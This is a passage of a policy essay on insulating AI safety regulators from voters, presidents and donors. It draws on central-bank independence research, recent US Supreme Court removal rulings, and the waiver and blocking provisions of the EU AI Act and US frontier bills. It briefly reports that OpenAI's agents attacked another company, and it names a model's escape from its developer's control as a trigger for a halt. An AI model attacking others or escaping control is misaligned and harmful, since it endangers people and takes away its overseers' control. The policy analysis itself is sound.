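Lobbying is harder to measure than election spending. American disclosure forms list a company's total spending each quarter and the subjects it raised, but not how much it spent on each subject or which side it took. Individual cases give more detail. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported that when New York's legislature passed the act, the trade group Chamber of Progress called it "an eviction notice" for the state's AI startups, although the bill covered only companies that had spent over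 $100 million on computing power to train models. In Washington, opponents of regulation disrupted executive orders and stalled federal legislation, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*.

Lobbies benefit more from delay than from persuasion. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". If a bill never comes to a vote, the senators who block it don't have to defend a position in public.

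Not all wealthy people and officeholders press for weaker rules, though. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in October was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would probably make it harder to stop a dangerous release. But on 30 November Amodei asked for government power to block unsafe models, and for a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful model could help to build its successor (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). Wealthy supporters of safety rules have partly solved Olson's problem for the public by paying for its side of the campaign, but this makes the public dependent on what those donors want.

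### The president and the race with China

The strongest pressure for light rules comes from President Trump, who regards the industry as critical for global competition and a driver of the stock market, according to the Associated Press. He has said that communities that refuse data centres will become "backwards and poor", according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the same priority, winning the race against China, through the AI Action Plan of July 2025, an executive order of December 2025 and the legislative proposals of March 2026.

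The argument is serious, and Amodei accepts part of it. He rejects a full pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Officials may also know more about Chinese progress than voters do, in which case an unpopular decision to relax a rule could be right.

The administration has not applied the argument consistently. According to Lau and colleagues, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, lobbied for months before the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. No group of voters had asked the government to loosen this rule, which was meant to preserve the country's lead, and the change benefited one of the industry's largest companies.

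### Could voters change their minds?

Supporters of insulation from voters can fairly reply that the polls in the table measure support for caution among people who were not told what they would have to give up for it. People on the flood plain might well likewise tell a pollster that the state should not pay for levees, then change their minds when their own houses were in danger.

The costs of strict AI rules could be large. Some economists believe that AI spending has kept the United States out of a recession, according to The Contrarian's *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*. Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value within days of Huang's brief resignation in November. If a regulator blocked a leading model and share prices fell that far, millions of people would see their retirement savings shrink. International competition is also the one area where voters think AI does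 more good than harm, by 38 percent to 32 in Fox News' April 2026 poll, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*.

Attention fades as well. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in June 2027, they would take effect in December 2028, a month too late for voters to punish a delay in that year's presidential election. Voters also have no settled view of which party to punish. The April poll put Democrats ahead 51 to 46 on handling AI, a lead within the margin of error. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that a New York Times/Siena poll in September put Republicans slightly ahead.

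Two pieces of evidence weaken this reply. Concern has grown as more people have used AI. Gallup found that 47 percent of adults under 30 now think AI does more harm than good, up from 27 percent in 2024. Supporting the ballot measures also meant accepting a cost, since CBS found earlier in the year that more people thought data centres good than bad for local tax revenue. About 77 percent of voters still chose limits, even though campaigners say the industry outspent them by about 100 to 1, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). But a town that turns away a data centre mostly gives up money it never had, which feels different from losing a job or savings.

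### Insulation from whom

A law can protect a regulator from voters, from the executive or from donors, and each needs different tools.

| Protection from | What might happen without it | Tools that help | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | A popular swing against a costly rule | Terms that outlast a government; a statute that is hard to amend | A lax regulator whom voters cannot remove |
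| The executive | The president orders a waiver, or dismisses the official who refuses it | For-cause protection; a secure budget; power to act and publish without a minister's approval | The president's choice of appointees |
| Donors | Companies get exemptions in return for money or jobs | Public records of meetings; limits on later work in the industry; fees set by law | Lobbying of Congress to change the law itself |

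A measure that protects regulators from one group can also change how much influence other groups have. A fourteen-year term protects a commissioner from the next president, but also from the voters who elected that president to get stricter rules. Publishing test results makes it harder for the executive to grant a quiet waiver and gives voters more influence. Many donors reach regulators through the president, so protecting regulators from the executive also blocks that route. Donors' influence inside the agency is a separate danger.

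The evidence up to December 2026 supports protecting AI safety rules from the executive and donors more strongly than it supports protecting them from voters. A designer who accepts this evidence would give the regulator a secure budget and require it to publish its findings and its written reasons for every waiver, and to record its meetings with companies. Very long terms of office would be less useful, unless the designer expected voters to turn against the rules in the next recession.

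### What would settle the question

The timing of future waivers would be good evidence of who is pressing for weaker rules. A government trying to please voters would probably loosen rules shortly before an election or after news of job losses, and claim credit for it. A government trying to please donors would probably wait until the months after an election and make changes to thresholds or definitions that few people notice.

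Votes in the new Congress will provide another test. If members who received Leading the Future's money oppose the frontier safety bills more often than colleagues from the same party and similar districts, the money may have influenced their votes. Researchers would also need to compare what the members said before receiving it, because the group may have funded people who already agreed with it.

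Pollsters could test how firmly voters support strict rules. They could ask half of a sample whether the government should block an unsafe model, and ask the other half whether it should do so if that meant losing 50,000 jobs or giving China a six-month lead. If support is only slightly lower in the second group, and stays high when pollsters repeat the question after a market crash, voters are reliable enforcers and the rules don't need to be insulated from them.

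The release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026 was a small test of this kind. In September, 64 percent of adults in an AP-NORC poll still said AI was developing too fast, close to the 60 percent who told Fox in January that its use was moving too quickly. But OpenAI's agents had attacked another company in July, which gave voters a new reason to worry, so the poll doesn't measure how they would have reacted to the Chinese model alone.

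## Would legal independence bind a government?

Congress could shield an AI regulator from the president and the industry's donors only by passing a law, and a later Congress could repeal that law. Bennett McCallum's *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) raised this objection to the standard argument for independent central banks. If people have no reason to believe a government's promise of low inflation, it is hard to see why they should believe its promise to leave the central bank alone.

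### Fining the central banker

Economists at the time were discussing contracts that would fine a central banker for inflation. In the earlier example, a fine of 6 for each point of inflation would be just enough to make a banker who shares society's priorities choose zero. But the government has to collect the fine. Once people have signed wage contracts expecting zero inflation, the government gains 3.6 by surprising them, so it quietly tells the banker that she won't have to pay. McCallum concluded that such contracts "merely relocate" the problem.

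An AI commissioner would be in a similar position. A minister could not order her to approve a failed model, but his government would still influence her budget, her powers and whether her office continued to exist.

McCallum also argued that a central bank without a binding commitment need not give in to the temptation to create surprise inflation. It can see that doing so gains nothing on average, so it can refrain and still cushion the economy against shocks. He repeated both points a year later in *Crucial Issues Concerning Central Bank Independence*.

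For AI, this suggests that a long term of office could help even if the official has ordinary priorities. In the blocking game, a state that stops one unsafe model recovers its loss once developers make the next one safe. A minister who expects to leave before the next release has little reason to accept the loss, whereas a commissioner in the second year of a ten-year term has good reason to accept it, provided that nobody can cut her term short.

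### Who has to agree

Rogoff answered this kind of objection by saying that independence only has to put useful obstacles in a government's way. Keefer and Stasavage (2003) explain in *The limits of delegation* that these obstacles come from veto players, and that delegation binds a government when several of them would have to agree to reverse it.

Suppose the strictness of AI rules is measured from 0 to 10. The president wants 3, the Senate wants 8, and overruling the agency takes a law that both accept. If the agency chooses 7, the president can't lower it, because the Senate prefers 7 to anything lower. If an election produces a Senate that wants 4, the president and the Senate both prefer 4 to 7 and can overrule the agency. A president who needed nobody's consent would replace 7 with 3.

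The agency is therefore safest when the politicians above it disagree, but this would also protect a lax agency. If the president prefers a strictness of 3 and the Senate prefers 8, a rule of 4 is as secure as a rule of 7.

Keefer and Stasavage tested the idea using data from several dozen countries between 1975 and 1994. Central bank independence did more to lower inflation in countries with several veto players, and those governments replaced central bank governors less often. The effect was stronger when the veto players' politics were further apart. Gilardi found that European regulators had less independence in countries with many veto players, so governments may delegate least where delegation would be most believable.

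In an earlier paper, *Checks and balances, private information, and the credibility of monetary commitments* (2002), Keefer and Stasavage argued that veto players should not matter for a fixed exchange rate, which needs less political protection because anyone can see when a government abandons it. They also argued that a fixed rate should help most when the public can't tell bad policy from bad luck. The public has the same difficulty with AI safety, which is a reason to prefer a few rules that outsiders can check, such as publishing every test result before release.

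### What central banks show

In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), Alesina and Summers compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Germany and Switzerland had the most independent central banks and average inflation of about 3 percent. New Zealand and Spain had the least independent ones and average inflation of about 8 percent. Independence had no visible relation to growth or unemployment, so low inflation did not seem to require slower growth or higher unemployment.

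Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, scored the central bank laws of 72 countries on 16 features, such as the governor's term and the limits on lending to the government. Legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where the turnover of central bank governors predicted inflation much better. Argentine law, for example, gave the governor a four-year term, but governors customarily offered to resign whenever the government or the finance minister changed, and they lasted about a year on average.

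Turnover is an imperfect measure too, because high inflation can lead to a governor's dismissal. Cukierman and his colleagues found signs that turnover and inflation each affected the other. Their result still gives reason for caution about Gilardi's scores for regulators' legal independence, which he adapted from their index.

Campillo and Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*, doubted even the result for rich countries. They compared 62 countries between 1973 and 1994 and found that legal independence explained very little of the difference in inflation after allowing for other factors, such as openness to trade, public debt and past inflation.

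In *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995), Adam Posen argued that some countries have both low inflation and independent central banks because their financial industry dislikes inflation and their political system lets it act on that effectively. When he included a measure of this opposition, independence had no separate effect on inflation. In a later study of 17 rich countries, he found that reducing inflation was no less painful where the central bank was independent. This is a problem for the commitment argument, because if independence made announcements more believable, people should have adjusted their wages and prices sooner and fewer should have lost their jobs.

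If Posen is right, an AI regulator will stay independent only as long as some powerful group wants it to. Insurers might become such a group, as might banks that fear AI-assisted hacking, but neither has yet shown the steady interest in AI safety that bankers have in low inflation.

*When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) sorted countries by how far their institutions restrain the people in power. Making the central bank independent reduced inflation in countries with moderate restraints. It did little where restraints were strong, probably because policy there was already reasonable. It also did little where they were weak, because rulers could ignore the law. In the countries where reform worked, government spending tended to rise afterwards, perhaps because politicians had found another way to please their supporters. A government that could no longer waive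 AI safety rules might likewise use subsidies or military contracts to help its favoured developers.

The United States has strong restraints on government in general, but they have been weak on AI. President Trump revoked Biden's reporting rule within hours of taking office. A statute might therefore do more for AI than the country's overall score for restraints would suggest, as long as it also limited what a president could do alone.

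Carola Binder's *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (2021) used country reports on 118 central banks from 2010 onwards and found that politicians put pressure on about a tenth of them in an average year, usually to loosen monetary policy. Strong legal independence did not prevent this, and pressure was associated with higher inflation. Thomas Drechsel used archives to count American presidents' personal contacts with Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. He estimated that six months of pressure half as strong as Richard Nixon's eventually raises prices by about 7 or 8 percent. The law protecting the Federal Reserve's governors was much the same under Nixon as under presidents who left them alone.

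Governments also take powers back openly. *Central bank independence in Latin America* (Bodea, 2022) examines how politicians in the region drew central banks into politics and reversed delegation to different degrees. In Turkey, a new presidential system let Recep Tayyip Erdoğan replace the central bank's governor by decree. He dismissed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021, and official inflation reached 85 percent in October 2022.

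These studies give some support to the view that legal independence is one of several obstacles to a government going back on its commitments. Independence would probably do less for AI safety than for inflation, because an AI regulator's giving in to political pressure is harder to detect.

### The two rulings of 29 June 2026

American law now makes the first obstacle, protection from dismissal, almost impossible to create. The Supreme Court settled this in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). President Trump had fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), telling them that their service did not fit his administration's priorities, although a statute allowed him to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

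Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a majority of six, held that this restriction violated the separation of powers because the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must be able to dismiss the people who use it on his behalf. The ruling overturned what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the same restriction.

He treated the FTC's power as executive because the agency writes rules with the force of law, enforces them through its own proceedings, and sues companies in federal court. Sunstein's proposed AI commission would write rules and impose fines. The regulators in the three main frontier safety bills could block a model, which is at least as strong a power. A five-member commission would fare no better than a single director, since the FTC had five members.

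Roberts also disputed that protection from the president produces neutral experts. He argued that it often makes an agency more obedient to Congress, quoting a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who was not yet a justice. An AI commission protected only from the president could still face pressure from the chair of a committee that controls its budget if a developer is building data centres in the chair's state.

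Ignoring the ruling could also backfire on Congress. When the court finds a removal restriction unconstitutional, it usually strikes out that clause and leaves the rest of the law in place. If Congress gave a commission the broad powers Callander wants because it trusted the commissioners' independence, a court could remove that independence and leave the president in charge of the powers. Congress could guard against this by specifying in the law that the powers lapse if a court strikes down the restriction.

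On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five Supreme Court justices sided with Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire over allegations of mortgage fraud. Published summaries of the ruling differ, partly because Roberts's opinion goes well beyond the point that decided the case.

| Question | The majority's answer |
|---|---|
| Can courts review a president's claim that he has cause? | Yes |
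| What counts as cause? | Misconduct serious enough to show unfitness for the post; the majority gave no full definition |
| Did Cook get a fair process? | No. She was due an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. The case turned on this point |
| Can a court keep a governor in office during the lawsuit? | Yes, if she is likely to win and meets the other usual conditions |
| Is the governors' protection constitutional? | Yes |
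| Did Trump have cause to fire Cook? | Not decided; he may try again with a proper process |

Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026) correctly bases the decision on the missing notice and hearing but leaves out the constitutional question. Lucas (2026), in *High Court Makes High-Stakes Ruling in Federal Reserve Case*, wrote that the firing broke the rule that removal must be for cause, but the majority did not decide that. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Allows Federal Reserve Governor To Remain In Office* rightly notes that the question remains open.

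The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) treats the constitutional answer as part of the holding. That reading is fair, but the government had not disputed the point, and the case reached the justices as a request for a temporary order. Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected in dissent that the question was outside the case and that the answer was in "serious tension" with *Slaughter*. According to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*, Trump responded by promising "appropriate action immediately".

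### Why AI would not get the Federal Reserve's exception

The majority in *Cook* accepted a version of the commitment argument. Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton, who wrote in 1790 that a national bank needed directors who could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies". But he upheld the Federal Reserve's protection because of its history. The First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, were largely free of presidential control, and the Federal Reserve continued that tradition.

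The Congressional Research Service expects the justices to look for founding-era precedents when they judge other agencies, but an AI regulator would have none, because the early republic had no body that licensed dangerous technologies. An AI regulator would also look much more like the FTC than the Federal Reserve, which sets its own budget and shares interest-rate decisions with privately owned regional banks.

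Congress probably can't get round this by giving the job to the Federal Reserve. In a footnote, Roberts warned that the ruling did not imply that Congress could add regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Checking how banks use AI might be close enough to monetary policy, but deciding whether a developer may release a model almost certainly isn't.

Even the Federal Reserve's position supports McCallum. Roberts wrote that Congress could let the president remove governors at will. The president chose only five of the Second Bank's 25 directors, but Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of its charter in 1832, won re-election and ended the bank.

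### What Congress can still protect

*Slaughter* concerned dismissal, so Congress can still insulate a regulator by giving it a narrow mandate, its own income and a duty to publish. But a president who can replace the regulator's head can often neutralise these protections. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve instead of yearly appropriations, and the Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, whom Trump had chosen, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau did not need its next payment. That July Congress nearly halved the maximum the bureau could draw.

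Legal duties should survive better when they leave the agency's director no choice. If a law required the agency to publish each test result within 30 days, a lenient director would break the law by withholding one, though someone would need the right to sue to enforce the requirement.

The justices also left room for bodies that only investigate and inform. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help it with its own work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has a head with a 15-year term whom only Congress can remove. A similar office could probably test AI models and publish the results, but it could not block a release, and it might need the executive's help to force developers to hand over models. This gives the fact-finding position a legal advantage in the United States. But such an office would depend on Congress.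 The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on science from the 1970s until 1995, when a new Republican majority stopped its funding.

Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) points out that *Slaughter* does not directly cover lower-ranking officers and civil servants, so Congress might be able to protect the career staff who test models at CAISI. But the ruling gives the government new arguments against such protection, and even with protection, a Commerce Secretary could reassign the testers or overrule them.

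Sunstein suggests that a president promise not to dismiss commissioners without cause. That promise would not entitle them to a hearing like Cook's, because her right to one came from a statute. The Supreme Court also wrote in 2010 that a president may restrain himself but cannot bind his successors by giving up their powers.

Such a promise can still make a dismissal politically damaging. In 1973 Nixon's Justice Department issued a regulation protecting the Watergate special prosecutor, Archibald Cox, from removal except for "extraordinary improprieties". Nixon had him fired that October. A federal judge ruled the dismissal illegal because the regulation was still in force, but Cox did not return. The public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor with firmer guarantees, who obtained the White House tapes. Dismissing an AI commissioner would have to cause similar anger to have the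 same effect, but few voters could name the heads of the agencies that protect them.

### The AI Office and the Meroni doctrine

The EU faces a different obstacle, because its treaties limit what its institutions may delegate. The Commission created the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024 and placed it in its digital policy department. Under the AI Act, only the Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models and impose fines. A panel of independent scientists can send the office a formal alert about a dangerous model, but the Commission decides how to respond.

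Parliament and the Council could move these tasks to a separate agency, but the Meroni doctrine, named after the 1958 case *Meroni v High Authority*, restricts the powers they could give it. The High Authority, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, had let private bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidise scrap metal. The Court of Justice ruled that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if courts can check their use against objective criteria, but not wide discretion, because the new body's judgement would then replace that of the institution the treaties made responsible.

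The court read this more generously in 2014, when Britain challenged the EU's financial markets agency, ESMA. The agency could temporarily ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) if the practice threatened financial stability. The judges upheld the power because the law set out when ESMA could act and what it had to consider.

An EU agency could probably block models that exceed a risk threshold written into law, but it probably couldn't decide how much risk of catastrophe Europeans should accept. Even enforcing the threshold would require a reliable measure of the risk. The usual compromise is to give the Commission the final say. The Single Resolution Board, for example, plans how to wind up failing banks, but its plans take effect only if the Commission endorses them.

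The European Central Bank escapes these limits because the treaties themselves guarantee its independence. All 27 member states would have to ratify an amendment to weaken that independence, so more veto players protect it than protect almost any other regulator's. The same requirement makes it very unlikely that governments will create an equivalent for AI.

The EU can, however, hold its own members to promises. Hungary reorganised its data protection authority at the start of 2012, which ended the commissioner's term more than two years early. The Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that this broke EU law, which requires such authorities to be independent. The ruling came too late to keep him in the post, but it made the legal consequences of doing the same again clearer. A member state cannot create its own enforcer of the AI Act's frontier rules with this protection, because those powers belong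 to the Commission.

### Where a government could insulate an AI regulator now

| Place | What the law allows | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | A regulator whose head the president can dismiss; probably a protected testing office within Congress | The president alone, for a regulator; Congress, for a testing office |
| EU | An agency with narrow powers that courts can check | Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal |
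| Britain | A commission with any of the usual protections | A majority in the House of Commons, which the House of Lords can delay |
| Japan | A commission with fixed terms and protection from dismissal, like its nuclear regulator | A majority in parliament |
| California | A state commission with protection from dismissal | State lawmakers or voters; Congress, by preemption |

Britain could act fastest, because Parliament could make the AI Security Institute, now part of a government department, independent with a single statute. It could reverse that just as easily. Japan made its nuclear regulator independent in 2012, after the Fukushima accident. In both countries, though, an insulated regulator would mostly deal with developers whose headquarters and most powerful models are abroad. It could keep a model off the home market, but that might not change how an American company builds it.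 China has its own developers, but the Communist Party does not allow regulators to operate outside its control.

California is the most promising place for an independent AI commission. *Slaughter* rests on Article II of the federal Constitution, which creates the presidency and does not govern state agencies, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the state. California's Public Utilities Commission already has much of the protection an AI commission would need. The governor appoints its members for six years, but removing one for misconduct or neglect takes a two-thirds vote in both houses of the legislature.

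California's voters could go further and create the commission themselves. In 2020 they set up a privacy agency by ballot measure, and lawmakers may amend that measure only in ways that further its purpose. If voters did the same for the commission, a governor who wanted to loosen the rules openly would have to go back to them. The main threat to the rules would still be federal. The Justice Department could challenge them in court, and Congress could preempt them with a single statute, though 41 senators could block it.

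## Escape clauses and political overrides

California's voters could protect an AI commission better than Congress can, but Congress could still preempt the commission's rules. Since politicians can eventually get around any independent body, the law might as well state when they may do so and make it difficult. An escape clause lets someone suspend a rule in stated circumstances, and an override lets politicians replace the body's decision with their own.

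Britain tried a rule with neither an escape clause nor a political override in the Bank Charter Act of 1844, which limited the banknotes the Bank of England could issue without gold to back them. When panics broke out in 1847, 1857 and 1866, the government told the Bank each time that it could ignore the limit, and promised to ask Parliament to excuse any breach. After 1847, bankers had as much reason as the settlers on the flood plain to expect a rescue. People would likewise doubt an AI rule without exceptions. If hackers were attacking hospitals and an unapproved model could find the weak points first, few people would expect a government to withhold the model because the statute allowed no waiver.

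A rule that is easy to suspend fails for a different reason. If a minister can waive it in a private letter, developers will ignore the rule and try to predict what she will want on the day of release.

### The price of overruling an official

Susanne Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, started with Rogoff's central banker, who minds inflation more than the public does, and let the government overrule the banker if it accepted a fixed penalty, such as bad headlines or a difficult vote. The government accepts the penalty only when the two disagree strongly, which happens after a large shock. The banker knows this, so after a large shock she gives way just enough to keep the government from overruling her.

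In the earlier monetary example, society's weight on output is 1.5, the banker's is 0.5, and people expect inflation of 1. Suppose overruling her adds 6.4 to the government's loss.

| Shock to output | Inflation if the banker decides alone | Inflation the government would choose | Government's gain from overruling her | Inflation the banker sets under threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1 |
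| −3 | 2 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 2 |
| −5 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 11.4 | 3.2 |

After a shock of −5, the central banker raises inflation to 3.2. This cuts the government's gain from overruling her to 6.4, just low enough that it leaves her alone. If shocks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, a shock worse than −3 occurs in about 7 percent of periods. People therefore expect inflation of about 1.02 instead of 1, and she loses almost no credibility by giving way.

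Lohmann proved that society does best when the penalty for overruling a central banker is above zero but not prohibitive. The option to overrule helps very little if the banker is moderate, because she already softens shocks herself. It helps more if she cares only about inflation. If overruling her then carries a penalty of 14.4, society's average loss falls from 12.0 to about 11.0. An override is therefore most useful when the official's priorities are far from the public's, as those of a very cautious AI commissioner would be.

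In the blocking game, an unsafe model is worth 10 to society and causes expected harm of 6, so a minister would gain 4 by waiving the rule. Suppose the commissioner gives harm triple weight, counting it as 18, and the minister loses 8 if he overrules her. In ordinary cases he lets her decision stand, because 4 is less than 8. If attacks on hospitals raise the model's value to 15, the commissioner still objects, because 15 is less than 18, but the minister would now gain 9 from a waiver, which is more than he would lose by overruling her. Either he overrules her, or she anticipates this and grants a limited waiver herself.

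A safety rule can still deter skimping if waivers are occasional. For example, a developer that spends 2 on safety earns 6, while one that skimps earns 8 with a waiver and nothing without one. The developer will skimp only if it thinks the chance of a waiver is above three in four. If safety costs 5, that threshold falls to three in eight.

### Three overrides that no government has used

New Zealand's central bank law of 1989 made stable prices the bank's objective. Section 12 let the government substitute another objective by formal public order for up to 12 months at a time. No government has used the power, and none has had much need to, because the finance minister and the bank's governor could rewrite their published agreement on the inflation target. The government elected in 1990 gave the bank an extra year to reach the target, and the coalition formed in 1996 widened the target from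 0–2 percent to 0–3 percent. These changes were also public, but they embarrassed governments much less than an order setting aside stable prices would have.

The Bank of England Act 1998 gives the Treasury a reserve power to direct the Bank on interest rates. The Treasury must first consult the governor and be satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require a direction. It must then lay the order before Parliament. The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it, and after three months even if they do. The Treasury did not use the power even in the financial crisis of 2008. The Bank cut its rate to 0.5 percent by March 2009 on its own, so the Treasury had no need to override it.

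Canada's power to override its central bank came out of a dispute with James Coyne, the governor of the Bank of Canada, who kept money tight while unemployment was high. In 1961 the government, which had earlier disclaimed responsibility for monetary policy, asked him to resign. When he refused, it introduced a bill declaring his post vacant. The House of Commons passed the bill and the Senate rejected it, after which Coyne resigned. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, took the job on the understanding that the government was ultimately responsible for monetary policy and would have to say so openly if it disagreed with him. Since 1967 the law has let the finance minister, with the cabinet's approval, give the governor a written directive that must be specific and cover a stated period. The minister must publish the directive and lay it before Parliament.

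No Canadian finance minister has issued a directive to the Bank of Canada. Governors have indicated that they would probably resign if they received a directive they could not support, so the minister would have to explain both the directive and the resignation. Before 1967, a minister could blame the bank for an unpopular policy while privately pressuring it. The directive power made that excuse less convincing.

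The record can't show how well these overrides work. An override may go unused because the bank has never felt much pressure, because it gives way whenever the pressure is severe, as in Lohmann's model, or because the government prefers quieter methods, such as a new target or a more agreeable governor.

### Waivers in the EU's AI Act

Lohmann's test asks whether setting a rule aside costs a politician enough. The AI Act offers three ways to do it.

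| Provision | Who decides | On what finding | How publicly | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security exclusion | Governments and their suppliers | None, if the system serves only military, defence or national security purposes | No notice | Permanently |
| Early use of a high-risk system | A national authority | Exceptional reasons, such as public security, health or key industrial assets | It informs the Commission and other member states | A limited period, while the maker finishes the required checks |
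| Higher computing threshold for the strictest duties on models | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The old threshold no longer reflects the state of the art | A published legal act | Until the Commission or legislators change it |

The exclusion applies even without an emergency. A company that sells a model to the public must still follow the Act if an army also uses it, but the Act doesn't cover a system built solely for an intelligence service. Nobody has to justify the exclusion or reconsider it later.

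The provision on early use has more safeguards. The authority must first conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, and the Commission and other governments have 15 days to object. Police forces can use a system first and apply for authorisation afterwards, but if the authority refuses, they must stop using it and discard the results. These safeguards apply only to high-risk systems such as biometric software. The EU has postponed the main duties for these systems to December 2027 at the earliest.

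The Act has no emergency waiver for frontier models, but the Commission could loosen the rules by raising the threshold for the strictest duties, now 10²⁵ computing operations. Parliament and the Council each have three months to block such a change, but Parliament needs a majority of all its members, so an absence has the same effect as a vote for the change. The Commission must not lower the overall level of protection when it shortens the Act's list of high-risk uses, but the Act sets no such condition for changing the model threshold.

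The Commission can also accept a developer's argument that a model above the threshold poses no unusual risk. It must publish a list of the models covered by the strict duties, but the Act doesn't require it to publish its reasons for leaving one out, so outsiders would have to notice that a model was missing.

### Blocking powers in the American bills

The most detailed American text is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the Secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk". Such a risk is a present or impending one that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

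The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, which would last at most 45 days. A final order would need written reasons and would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days. A developer could demand a hearing on a provisional order and challenge a final one in a federal court in Washington. The court could overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

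These limits resemble those on the British Treasury, but they restrain a politician who wants to be strict. Under the bill, no one in the federal government, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. Had the bill been law in June, the government would have had to follow the procedure to use export controls against Anthropic on that ground. But the suspension lasted only 19 days, and a provisional order may last up to 45. The Secretary would not have had to publish the order until easing or lifting it, or at all if it had lapsed.

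A Secretary who wanted to be lenient would face far fewer obstacles. The bill would require the largest developers to hire a licensed outside assessor. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but nothing would require the Secretary to act or to explain why not. Assessors' regular reports would reach the public in redacted form, but the bill doesn't require anyone to publish their urgent supplementary reports. However, state attorneys general who signed up for the referrals would receive them, so the Secretary could not count on keeping a warning quiet. The Secretary could also let a block expire. Congress would then get a notice with reasons, but the public would not.

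The bill would also let the Commerce Department raise, but not lower, the thresholds that decide which models and developers are covered. The department would have to consider advances in algorithms, but these are a reason to lower the threshold, because they make it possible to build a dangerous model with less computing power. It would have to invite comments, publish its reasons and wait 180 days before an increase took effect, so it could not grant an exemption quickly. Only Congress could reverse an increase. The 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal is more cautious. According to Biometric Update, the energy secretary could propose a new definition of the systems that bill covers, but the change would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

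Like the AI Act, the FRONTIER Act exempts the government, because harm from lawful federal activity doesn't count as a catastrophic risk. The bill may still change. Lau and colleagues report that its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it in November so that it would displace only weaker state laws.

Under OpenAI's plan, a developer may release its model if CAISI's test is late, which in effect waives the test without anyone having to approve the waiver. Suppose CAISI has two teams, each test takes three weeks and the deadline is 30 days. If five developers submit models on the same day, the teams finish two tests and the other three models could be released untested. Such rushes are likely in a race because rivals often respond to one another's releases with their own. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, who annotated the plan provision by provision,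 suggests a time-limited extension instead. One extra month would let the two teams finish four of the five tests.

Anthropic's draft sets nearly the same level of harm as the FRONTIER Act but leaves the decision to a federal judge, and a halt would presumably last as long as the judge ordered. According to Baker Botts, the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The firm points out that no incident the leading developers have disclosed has caused harm on that scale. But the test concerns foreseeable harm, and a judge would have to accept a forecast, so the lack of such incidents offers limited reassurance to both the bill's supporters and its critics.

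The SAFE AI Act would give the government "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. Her announcement doesn't say how long a block could last or whether the regulator would have to publish it, and the sponsors were still taking comments on the text in late November. The MONITOR Act would also let the Commerce Department block dangerous models. The shutdown power in the AI Kill Switch Act would come later, once an AI system causes certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring.

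### What makes a waiver costly

The American bills mostly require officials to justify blocking a model, but a safety rule meant to survive political pressure also needs to require them to justify allowing one. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour referral would be a convenient trigger for that requirement. Congress could give the Secretary, say, 14 days to issue an order or publish the reasons for refusing, with the dangerous technical details removed.

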